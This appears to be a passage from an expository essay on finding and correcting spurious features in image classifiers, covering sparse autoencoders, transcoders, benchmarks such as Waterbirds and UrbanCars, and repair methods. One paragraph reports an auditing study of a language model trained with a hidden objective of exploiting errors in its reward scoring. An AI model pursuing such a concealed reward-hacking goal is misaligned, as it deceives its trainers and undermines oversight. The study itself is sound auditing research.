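A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network. To find out how one feature contributes to another, Chen, Li and Peng used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the network's computation. A vision transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between patches, and small networks called MLPs, which process each patch separately. The transcoder reads the input $x^l$ of the MLP in layer $l$ and predicts its output $y^l$ from the dictionary units of that layer and all earlier ones:

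$$z^l = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l), \qquad \hat{y}^l = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l} z^{l'},$$

where $\phi$ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on activity like the one above.

Once trained, the transcoder has fixed weights, so Chen and colleagues could calculate how strongly a unit $s$ pushes a later unit $t$ without running any pictures:

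$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

with the sum taken over the layers between them. Two units that are never active together can still have a large weight by accident. To reduce this problem, the researchers multiplied each weight by the share of the data in which both units are active.

To check the result, they set the ten most influential units for each of 50 ImageNet classes to their average activity. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22 in CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, and from 0.70 to 0.44 in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. When they did the same to randomly chosen units, both networks scored 0.66. The calculated weights therefore identify units that the networks depend on, at least in groups of ten.

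### Graffiti, bird feeders and waterbirds

Chen and colleagues search for spurious features automatically by taking the dictionary unit that contributes most to a class and looking for other units that strongly influence it but are seldom active with it in pictures of the class. In the ImageNet transformer, this method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

Both spurious features were already known from the ImageNet search by Neuhaus and colleagues. Recovering them shows that the rule can find a real spurious feature without a list of suspected features, which most of the tests in the previous section could not do. But two classes out of a thousand are too few to show how many spurious features the rule misses or how many harmless ones it picks out. A person also has to look at the pictures and recognise the graffiti. The rule may be weakest for rare features,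 because the measure of influence includes how often two units are active together, so a feature that seldom accompanies its class needs a very large raw weight to count as influential.

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove a spurious feature, using CLIP and the Waterbirds dataset. They sorted the training pictures by water or land background and found the units that mattered for each group. They assumed that units on both lists identify the bird and those on only one list identify the background. They then set the presumed background units to their average activity. The table compares the result with other methods.

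| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Concepts removed by hand (SpLiCE) | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Random units | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The gain for waterbirds on land is large, and the loss for landbirds is small. But the researchers could sort the pictures by background only because they knew that background was the problem. The tree team could sort its photographs into green and not green in the same way, but only if it had already found that green was the basis of its error.

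The sorting also carries a risk, because most waterbirds in the training pictures are on water. A unit for webbed feet might therefore appear only on the water list, and the procedure would then remove a core feature along with the background. The accuracies for the two groups also don't show how much of the gain comes from the background. Ablating random units pushed answers towards "landbird", which raised one score to 1.00 and cut the other to 0.22. An equally crude push towards "waterbird" would raise the score for waterbirds on land. The best check would be the accuracy for landbirds on water, the other kind of conflict case, but the paper reports only the two groups in the table.

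The residual replacement model, from the 2025 paper on naming units, gives better evidence that a single unit can matter. It places a sparse autoencoder at each layer of a vision transformer and estimates how much a unit $u$ contributes to a class score $m$ through a unit $d$ in the next layer:

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u - u').$$

This multiplies the effect of $d$ on the score by the effect of $u$ on $d$, and by how far $u$ is from its median activity $u'$. Keeping only the strongest links in each layer gives an account short enough for a person to read. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the account begins with units for green, adds units for round shapes in the middle layers, and ends with a unit specific to Granny Smiths.

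The researchers took seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features and examined one picture from each that contained the feature. In every class, one of the few most important units represented that feature. For the freight car, the final unit drew on units for graffiti, containers and wheels. The researchers then ablated the one spurious unit in each class. Overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848, while the average AUC for distinguishing pictures of the real object from pictures with only the spurious feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A repair that used each class's whole training set reached 0.917.

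Here too, the researchers knew from the earlier search which classes to examine and what to look for. But "graffiti" was one of only three items on the list, and someone who had never heard of the problem would probably have wondered why it was there. To discover such a problem, a person only has to read the account of a picture that contains the feature. Green leaves would be harder to notice, since few people would find it odd that a tree detector has a unit for foliage.

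### Units whose removal changes nothing

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, obtained a very different result. He trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units on its last layer of features. He picked eight units that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. For each unit, he took the 50 patches that activated it most and tried two kinds of ablation.

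| What was changed | Average fall in the correct class's score | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred the patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blurred the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurred a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Switched the unit off everywhere in the picture | 0.098 | 0% |

The units marked places that mattered to the network, but switching them off made almost no difference.

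If a classifier's answer stays the same when a feature is removed, that is weak evidence by itself that the classifier doesn't rely on the feature. The two-weight detector still answers "tree" without greenness, which it mostly relies on. A test on ordinary pictures can therefore miss a unit that decides the answer when features conflict. The residual replacement study avoided this problem by testing pictures that contained only the spurious feature. However, the two-weight detector doesn't fully explain the aircraft network's result, because the detector's score falls by nine-tenths and the aircraft network's fell by only 0.098.

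Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence over many units, so removing one leaves the rest. The wider blur is also a much larger change, since it removes everything in up to nine of the picture's 49 positions. The study covers only one network, one layer and eight units chosen by hand, none of which responded cleanly to just one part. If its result holds more widely, though, people can often use a named unit to learn where the network's evidence is but not what it is, and an attribution map can already show them where it is.

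Chen and colleagues found large effects when they ablated ten units at once, which fits Sharma's explanation. Ablating groups makes naming harder, because the team would need to know what ten units have in common.

### Would another dictionary contain the same units?

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, but starting from different random weights, learn different features. If a unit for green against sky appears in one run but not in the next, whether the team finds it depends partly on luck.

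Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this affects ablation. He trained five dictionaries on the same layer of a vision network and paired each unit in one with the unit in another whose direction was most similar overall. He then ablated both and compared the changes, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, in the network's output:

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

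A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. The table gives the results for DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP, trained on images with text.

| Network and layer | Dictionary units | Pairs that passed | Units that passed in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
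| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

When Li shuffled the pairs, none passed, so the agreement is not an accident. The failures are also hard to explain as the second dictionary splitting a feature into pieces, because even a weighted combination of all its units rarely reproduced the effect of a unit that had no close match.

A team can rely less on luck by training several dictionaries. If each run had a 40% chance of producing a clear unit for greenness, and the runs were independent, five runs would have a 92% chance ($1 - 0.6^5$) of producing at least one. But somebody would then have to name five times as many units. Li tried to name units automatically from outlines of objects in the pictures, and more than nine in ten got no name. Many of these may respond to colours, textures or parts, which the outlines don't record, so a person might be able to name more of them.

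The dictionaries may differ because more than one set of features can sometimes explain the same activity. In the layer with four units, for example, a tree beside a lake activates every unit, and two other pairs of features would produce exactly the same activity and score equally well on the objective. Stępień and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and others, which found that sparse autoencoders do not find a single standard set of units.

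*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen if a few features vary much more than the rest. If nine of 100 features each had 25 times the variance of each of the others, those nine would make up 71% of the total. A spurious feature that seldom appears has little variance, so an autoencoder could leave it out and still account for almost as much of the total. The same study found that, in real networks, autoencoders with partly random settings were as easy to interpret as fully trained ones. Similarity among the pictures that activate a unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit corresponds to something the network has learned.

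### Google DeepMind's negative results

The best-known setback for sparse autoencoders came from work on language models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionary units help detect harmful intent in requests that differ from the training examples. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to labelled examples, did better and needed less computation. The team decided to give lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders.

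Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, publicly objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that the decision rested on much more than this experiment. He said that other applications had failed, that the dictionaries had missing and merged features, and that the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He still thought dictionaries were promising for finding things nobody had anticipated.

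The negative result therefore has little bearing on the tree team's problem. The DeepMind researchers knew they were looking for harmful intent and had labelled examples of it, which is the situation where a linear probe works best. The tree team has no labels for a feature it hasn't thought of. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a result closer to that problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but simple methods gave similar results. They also point out that the positive reports from other groups each study a single example in detail.

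In vision networks, classifiers built on dictionary units have had mixed success after a distribution shift. Olson and colleagues trained one on the units of a DINOv2 dictionary and compared it with a classifier trained on the network's ordinary activity. The dictionary classifier was more accurate on difficult natural photographs (61.8% versus 58.2%) but less accurate on paintings, cartoons and sculptures (66.3% versus 75.2%). A classifier can rely on a spurious unit as easily as on anything else, so splitting the activity into units does not prevent such errors until someone decides which units to leave out.

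### What would count as finding an unknown basis

In all the image studies above that removed a spurious feature, the researchers already knew what the feature was. Stępień and colleagues say the same of most attempts to edit networks through dictionary units, where the relevant concepts "are not in fact unknown".

A convincing test would give searchers a classifier whose basis they don't know. They would have to name a feature, predict which new pictures the classifier will get wrong, and only then collect those pictures. The organisers would include some sound classifiers to count false alarms, and would have a second group search without access to the network's internals.

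Marks and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model in 2025. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained then investigated it, and three found the objective. The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. This is good evidence that people can discover a basis they were not told about, but weaker evidence for reading internal features in particular, because Marks later said that searching by meaning had been a good alternative in this exercise.

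Only part of this applies to the tree detector. Investigators can question a language model and read the passages that activate a dictionary unit, which often express the idea in words. A photograph of a leafy tree contains green, branches, sky and summer light, and no caption identifies which of them activated the unit. People could also describe the hidden objective in a sentence, because people had designed it. And the teams had a reason to search hard, which the owners of a detector with 99% accuracy usually lack.

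*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests an automated agent that looks for the attributes an image classifier depends on. The benchmark consists of 130 vision models built to depend on chosen attributes, in 18 categories. The agent proposes an attribute, runs experiments, checks whether its explanation predicts the model's behaviour, and starts again if it doesn't. Checking and starting again improved its results. The benchmark can't include attributes that its designers didn't think of, but the agent also reported dependencies in CLIP and in a widely used object detector, where nobody had deliberately introduced any.

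Methods that read internal features must also be compared with methods that don't. *UNBOX* (2026) uses only a classifier's output probabilities to search for the descriptions that activate a class most. It found that one classifier recognised baseball players largely by outdoor sports settings, daisies by the vegetation behind them, and the space bar by someone typing at a keyboard.

Internal methods may have an advantage when people wouldn't think to suggest the feature. *From What to How* (2025) splits the activity of CLIP models into sparse components, measures how much each contributes to an answer, and compares its meaning with what the class should involve. Components that contribute a lot but don't fit the class are treated as suspect. In a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, this method flagged red backgrounds. The comparison relies on another model trained on pictures and text,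 which may have spurious associations of its own. Such a model would probably associate trees with green foliage, so the comparison might miss the tree team's fault.

### Can a partial reading clear a classifier?

Suppose the team names 500 dictionary units and finds nothing spurious among them. The drone company still couldn't conclude that the detector is sound, because a spurious feature might be in a unit that nobody has named, or in the part of the network's activity that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

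A dictionary can score highly even if it leaves out a feature that strongly affects some pictures, because such scores are averages. If a watermark changes the tree score by 10 points but appears in only one picture in 1,000, leaving it out causes an average error of 0.01 points. Covering more of the network's activity also makes the units harder to name. When Chen and colleagues allowed more active units or used a larger dictionary, their transcoder reproduced the network better, but its units were less likely to have a single meaning.

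Marks replies that a complete and accurate reading may not be worth much more than a rough one. He argues that if interpretability is going to be useful at all, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar change of aim at DeepMind, from fully reverse-engineering networks to work that researchers can check on specific tasks. Marks's answer is fair for anyone who wants to find faults, just as a doctor's examination is worth having even though it can't prove that a patient is healthy. But his answer doesn't help the drone company decide whether to let the detector steer.

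A better reply is that the company may not need to know what the unread part contains, as long as it can measure how much that part matters each time. In many networks, the final score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activity. The score of any photograph $x$ then splits exactly into a part that comes from the named units and a part that comes from everything else:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{named}}(x) + S_{\text{rest}}(x).$$

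Suppose the team has found and named a unit for branching but doesn't know that the detector also uses greenness. In the two-weight detector, a tree with a misleading greenness signal scores −8, with 1 from branching and −9 from the rest. The branching score alone points to a tree, but the total leads the detector to report no tree. The drone could slow down or go round whenever the two disagree, even if nobody knew where the −9 came from. This check could catch a confident error whose basis is unknown, which the classifier's own probability of 0.0003 for a tree could not do.

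The check depends on the names being right. The dictionary may have merged branching and greenness into one unit, which the team labelled "branching" because every picture that activates it shows a tree with branches. If so, a bare oak won't activate the unit, and the named part and the rest will both indicate that there is no tree. To discover the mistake, the team would have to test the unit on pictures of bare trees.

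## Correcting an error with and without knowledge of its basis

If the team's detector misses bare trees, the obvious repair is to photograph more of them and retrain it. According to the fourth premise, nobody can target such a repair, or confirm that it worked, without knowing the basis of the error. These two claims need separate treatment because a repair may work even if nobody can show that it has.

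### A repair that moves the error

The two-weight detector has only one spurious feature, so a repair that removes it leaves nothing but branching. With a second spurious feature, that is no longer true. Suppose the team photographed its trees in bright sunshine and everything else in dim light. Every training input is now $y \times (1, 3, 3)$, where the numbers measure branching, greenness and brightness. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are

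$$w = \tfrac{1}{19}(1, 3, 3),$$

since $1^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 = 19$. Branching contributes 0.05 of an ordinary tree's score, and greenness and brightness contribute 0.47 each.

A customer reports that the detector missed a bare tree in flat grey light, which is the input $(1, -3, 0)$. The team goes out on a bright winter day, photographs bare trees, and adds them to the training data as $(1, -3, 3)$. The weights must now satisfy two conditions:

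$$w_1 + 3w_2 + 3w_3 \geq 1, \qquad w_1 - 3w_2 + 3w_3 \geq 1.$$

Any weight on greenness helps with one condition exactly as much as it hurts with the other, so the smallest solution sets that weight to zero. The weights become $(0.1, 0, 0.3)$, and brightness now contributes 0.9 of an ordinary tree's score.

| Tree | Input | Score before the repair | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leafy, bright sun | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 1 |
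| Bare, bright sun | (1, −3, 3) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Bare, grey light (the reported error) | (1, −3, 0) | −0.42 | 0.1 |
| Leafy, dusk | (1, 3, −3) | 0.05 | −0.8 |
| Bare, dusk | (1, −3, −3) | −0.89 | −0.8 |

The repair passes the checks that the team is most likely to make. The detector finds the reported tree, and it gives new photographs of bare trees in sunshine a full score. But it now misses leafy trees at dusk, which it found before, because the repair stopped greenness from making up for poor light.

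The result depends heavily on which photographs the team adds. Photographs of bare trees at dusk would have forced the weights to $(1, 0, 0)$, removing both spurious features. A team that knew the basis of the error would have known to take them, but a team that didn't might have taken them by chance. Adding the reported photograph itself would have been worse than what the team did. It gives weights of about $(0.36, -0.21, 0.43)$, so greenness lowers the score, and a leafy tree in grey light scores −0.29.

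### Town cars and country cars

Real networks can behave in much the same way. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for training networks to tell town cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a town or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object. These matches are independent, so both the background and the object conflict with the car in only 0.25% of the pictures.

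A network with standard training scored 97.6% on pictures mixed in the same proportions. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell when one or both of the spurious features conflicted with the car. They also tried repairs that use labels for the background, the object or both. The table gives the results for Group DRO, a method that trains the network to reduce its loss on the group where that loss is highest.

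| Labels used in training | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Object only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

The network in the first row resembles the three-feature detector before its repair. Each spurious feature can largely make up for the other, but the network fails when both conflict. Labels for one feature reduced reliance on it and increased reliance on the other. The same happened with all four label-based methods that Li and colleagues tested, and the fall in accuracy due to the unlabelled feature became 1.2 to 3.9 times as large. Labels for one feature still improved accuracy when both features conflicted, but labels for both worked much better.

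Their evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. They found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and that adding a similar watermark to every test picture cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained the last layer of a network on pictures with altered textures, it relied less on texture, but the watermark's effect on accuracy for cartons grew from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that increase amounts to three pictures. Several of the other increases they report on ImageNet are also tiny. The effects are large on UrbanCars, but they designed that dataset to contain two spurious features of similar strength.

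*MiMu* (2025) reports the same kind of shift in the opposite direction. Networks trained on pictures with a background shortcut relied on the background less when the researchers added a watermark as a second shortcut. In the linear example, adding brightness to the training data likewise cuts greenness's share of the score from 0.9 to 0.47. A shortcut may therefore look weak in one dataset only because the model also relies on another shortcut.

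### Repairs that need the basis

A team that knows its detector relies on greenness has several ways to act on this. It can collect or make counterexamples, such as bare trees and green nets. It can also change the loss. In 2017 Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed penalising a network for explanations that point to the wrong evidence. In a simple form, a person marks the irrelevant parts of each picture with $m_i = 1$ and everything else with 0, and training minimises

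$$\text{loss} + \lambda \sum_i m_i \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

so the network pays for letting those parts affect its score $S$. This suits a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. It suits greenness much less well, because the green pixels lie in the crown along with the branches. A more recent method called RR-ClArC avoids this difficulty by penalising sensitivity to a direction inside the network, much like the vector for "green" in a concept test.

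A penalty can also shift the error to another feature. In the three-feature detector, the gradient for greenness is simply $w_2$, so the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$ and the weights end up in the ratio

$$1 : \frac{3}{1+\lambda} : 3.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the weights approach $(0.1, 0, 0.3)$, the same weights that the bare trees in sunshine produced. The team knew that greenness was a problem and targeted it precisely, but the detector still misses leafy trees at dusk. Knowing the basis evidently requires knowing everything the answer depends on, not just one spurious feature.

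In 2021 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed how to edit the weights of one layer of a classifier so that the network treats one concept as another, for example snow under a vehicle as road. This can fix errors caused by snow without collecting a new dataset, but someone has to know that snow causes them. The edit may also leave the network relying on the road to recognize vehicles, since it only widens what the network treats as road.

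Other edits start from the units of a sparse autoencoder. Chen, Li and Peng's ablation on Waterbirds switched such units off while the network was running, whereas Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, changes the network's weights permanently. If $c_j$ is what the chosen dictionary unit adds to activity $j$ in the last layer, each output weight $w_{ij}$ becomes

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha|c_j|),$$

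where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, suppressing the unit for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.

This shows that the edit is precise, but turning off a class is easier than correcting one. Another of Flovik's edits is closer to a correction. It suppressed a dictionary unit that responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps, hardly changed on churches, and rose slightly on chain saws. The formula suggests that such side effects can arise when two concepts share a unit. If branching activates units 1 and 2 of a layer and greenness activates units 2 and 3, setting the weights from units 2 and 3 to zero removes greenness but also half of branching's contribution. Flovik did not test the method on a dataset with a known spurious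 correlation, so it is unclear how well it would correct one.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how deep in a network an edit can still work. They ran a network on a picture with a cue, such as a water background, and on a copy without it. At each layer $l$, they replaced the activity at the cue's location with the activity from the copy, and measured how much of the cue's effect this undid:

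$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l^{\text{edited}}}{z - z^{\text{without cue}}},$$

where $z$ is the score of the class that the network originally chose. Early in the network, $W_l$ was high. Typically about 60% of the way through, it fell and stayed low, because the cue's influence no longer depended on activity at that location. Their repair, Evidence Reset, trains a small extra network to choose an earlier layer and fill in the region from its surroundings. It needs a mask showing where the cue is in every picture, including those it meets in use.

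### Repairs that need groups

Group DRO asks for less than a full account of the basis. It divides the training pictures into groups, such as leafy trees, bare trees, green objects and other objects. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, but Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_w \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w; x, y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

With 9,900 ordinary pictures and 100 conflict cases, a detector can no longer make up for poor results on the 100 with good results on the rest. Like giving conflict cases extra weight, this method fails if the network memorises every bare tree in its training set, so large networks need limits on how closely they fit the training pictures.

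Someone also has to assign every picture to a group. The team could hardly sort its photographs by greenness without suspecting that greenness mattered, but it could sort them by month if it suspected that something changed with the seasons, without knowing what.

Last-layer retraining needs group labels for fewer pictures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks which rely on a spurious feature have often learned the core feature as well. Their method, DFR, keeps the rest of the network fixed and trains a new last layer on held-out pictures in which the groups are balanced. If the layer below already computes branching and greenness, the new layer only has to choose weights for them, and pictures in which the two conflict push those weights towards $(1, 0)$.

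This is encouraging for anyone worried about gradient starvation, because it suggests a network can learn a feature without giving it much weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same step in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to measure what the lower layers had learned, since a new last layer can do well only if the layers below contain information about the core feature. But retraining may fail when several spurious features are present. On UrbanCars, DFR with labels for both spurious features still lost 45.2 points of accuracy when both conflicted with the class.

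*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that retraining the last layer can help the worst group even when the held-out pictures have the same kind of imbalance as the training set. The researchers first suspected that the held-out set counteracts a collapse in how the last layer represents each class, but their experiments did not support this, so the repair evidently worked before anyone understood why.

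### Repairs that are meant to need neither

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, wanted to avoid the expense of labelling groups in the training set. Their method, JTT, trains a first network briefly and collects the set $M$ of training pictures it gets wrong. It then trains a second network in which those pictures count $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin M} \ell_i.$$

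If the first network relies on greenness, many of its mistakes will be conflict cases.

Suppose the first tree detector misclassifies 90 of the 100 conflict cases and 100 of the 9,900 ordinary pictures. If each mistake counts 50 times, conflict cases make up 23% of the weighted total instead of 1%. In the earlier calculation with two competing features, this would lower the balance point for greenness from 2.3 to 0.6. The method doesn't require anyone to know that the mistakes were about leaves. But if the 100 ordinary pictures are in $M$ because someone mislabelled them, their wrong labels will count 50 times in the second network's training. And if the training set contains no bare trees, there are no mistakes on them to give extra weight.

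Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, combined this idea with retraining only the last layer, giving more weight to examples that the original network predicts poorly. On several image and language benchmarks, they reported better results than other methods that trained without labels for the spurious feature.

Pruning is a more cautious approach. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon proposed in 2024 to weaken the parts of a network that clean, trusted examples do not activate. A simple version multiplies each weight by $a/(a+\lambda)$, where $a$ is the average squared activity of its unit on the clean examples. A unit that responds only to a watermark is inactive on pictures without watermarks, so its weight falls to zero and the spurious feature is removed even if nobody knew about it.

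The method does not help with green leaves, however, which are in nearly all of the team's pictures. In the two-weight detector, greenness has an activity of 3 and branching has an activity of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the method multiplies the weight on greenness by 0.9, from 0.3 to 0.27, and the weight on branching by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.05. Greenness then contributes 94% of an ordinary tree's score instead of 90%. The method depends on having examples that are free of the spurious feature, which is hard to confirm without knowing what the feature is.

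### A judge who knows what a tree is

Bender and colleagues' method, counterfactual distillation, creates the missing pictures. A generator changes a training picture until the classifier gives a different answer. A teacher, who may be a person, then compares the two pictures and decides whether the change altered the true class. If it didn't, the new picture goes into the training set with the original label, and the classifier trains again.

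The tree team's generator might start with an image of a leafy oak and remove leaves until the detector classified it as "no tree". A botanist would label the result a tree, and the team would add it to the training data with that label. The botanist doesn't need a theory about what the detector relies on, or any training in machine learning.

The researchers compared this method with repairs that had perfect group labels. They used 1,000 pictures with a strong spurious correlation for each of the first three tasks in the table. The last task is to classify follicles in images of rat ovaries as primordial or growing. The two types differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. The figures are average accuracies over four groups (each class with and without the spurious feature).

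| Repair | Smile (spurious: copyright tag) | Blond hair (spurious: gender) | Cancer slides (spurious: hospital) | Follicles (spurious: size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

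These averages can hide a bad result in one group. For example, the average would be about 79.6% if one group scored 18% and the other three scored 100%. Still, the method did best on three of the four tasks. It also worked when the training set contained no conflict cases, while methods that reweight existing pictures would have no such cases to reweight.

In most of these experiments, the teacher was not a human but a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A team with such data would hardly need the repair. The researchers tested a human teacher only on a synthetic task with coloured squares, where the person improved the classifier somewhat less than the second network did. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy, so the teacher's judgments do matter.

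The method also improved classifiers when the researchers had not planted a correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that it was correcting for spurious features that nobody had identified. If they are right, this is good evidence against the fourth premise, but the extra, correctly labelled pictures might have helped for more ordinary reasons.

Repairing the network raised its accuracy on the cancer slides from 55.3% to 78.7% with the best generator, but did not raise it with any of three older ones.

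### Does more knowledge give better repairs?

Wang and Lu compared several repairs on the same data and averaged the results over a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The last column shows how much the background still influences the network's probabilities, where 0 means no influence.

| Repair | What it needs | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group | Influence left, Waterbirds |
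|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 96.8 | 75.8 | 47.7 | 0.89 |
| Upweighting mistakes (JTT) | groups for tuning | 95.5 | 88.2 | 65.0 | 0.68 |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | groups in held-out pictures | 96.1 | 89.8 | 66.2 | 0.61 |
| Group DRO | groups in all training pictures | 95.0 | 91.0 | 68.9 | 0.64 |
| Evidence Reset | a mask of the cue | 96.3 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 0.14 |

Worst-group accuracy rises with the amount of knowledge each repair uses, but most of the improvement comes from the first step. JTT achieved about four-fifths of Group DRO's gain on both datasets without group labels in its training set. These results come from a single preprint whose own method did best, and figures for the same dataset vary between studies. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, for example, the unrepaired network's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was at most 28.4%.

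Liu and colleagues tuned JTT's settings on a small validation set with group labels, so JTT does not refute the claim that nobody can aim a repair without knowing the error's basis. The labels matter because every repair in the table lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, and a team that chose between these networks by average accuracy would keep the unrepaired one.

UrbanCars shows how one setting can decide which feature the repair affects. After one pass through the training data, the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues ran JTT with the mistakes from each stage:

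| Mistakes taken from | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| After one pass | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| After two passes | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

One pass reduced reliance on the background, and two passes reduced reliance on the object. Someone has to choose the number of passes, and with labels for only one of these features, they would favour the setting that reduces reliance on that feature.

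Correction does not depend entirely on labels. Both versions of JTT improved accuracy when both features conflicted. So did a penalty on large scores that *Gradient Starvation* had proposed, which uses no information about shortcuts in its loss. It reduced the fall in accuracy from 69.2 to 36.1 points without making either of the other two falls larger. The researchers used group labels to decide when to stop training, but they did the same for standard training, where the choice of labels made hardly any difference. Errors can therefore be corrected to some extent without knowing their basis, although the same penalty achieved almost nothing on ImageNet.

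Every repair requires some knowledge. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that shortcuts cannot be removed without some assumption about what they are like. For example, photographs and labels alone do not establish whether the detector is meant to find trees or to map the city's summer shade, and therefore whether greenness or branching is the shortcut to remove. Group labels, a set of clean examples and the botanist's judgment can each supply that information.

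But the botanist supplies knowledge of what a tree is, while the fourth premise is about knowledge of the detector's basis. People usually know far more about trees than about their detector. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about aiming a correction, since someone who can recognise a tree can help correct an error without being able to explain why the error occurred.

### How to confirm a repair

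The repaired three-feature detector finds the reported tree, but it relies on brightness more than it did before the repair. The feature that caused an error may also still affect the score after a repair. Suppose another repair gives the two-weight detector weights of 1 and 0.2. A tree with a greenness of −3 then scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so the detector finds it. A tree with a greenness of −6 scores −0.2, and the detector misses it for the same reason as before.

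The last column of Wang and Lu's table suggests that this happens in practice. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.0%, but the background kept much of its influence on the network's probabilities. Its residual influence was 0.64, compared with 0.14 after Evidence Reset. The exact figures are hard to interpret, because an unrepaired network should score 1 by Wang and Lu's definition and their table gives 0.89. Even so, the difference between the two methods is large enough to suggest that correct answers on conflict cases are weak evidence that a network has stopped using the cue.

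A team that knows which feature to suspect can test it directly by changing the greenness of an image, leaving the branches alone, and seeing whether the score changes. After the repair with bare trees in sunshine, the score would not change, which would confirm that the classifier no longer uses greenness, but the test would not show whether it uses brightness.

The team can look for new errors by running the old and new detectors on a large, varied collection of photographs and examining those where the detectors' answers differ. The leafy trees at dusk would be among these, even if no one had suspected that the light mattered. The photographs don't need to be labeled in advance, but some must have been taken at dusk.

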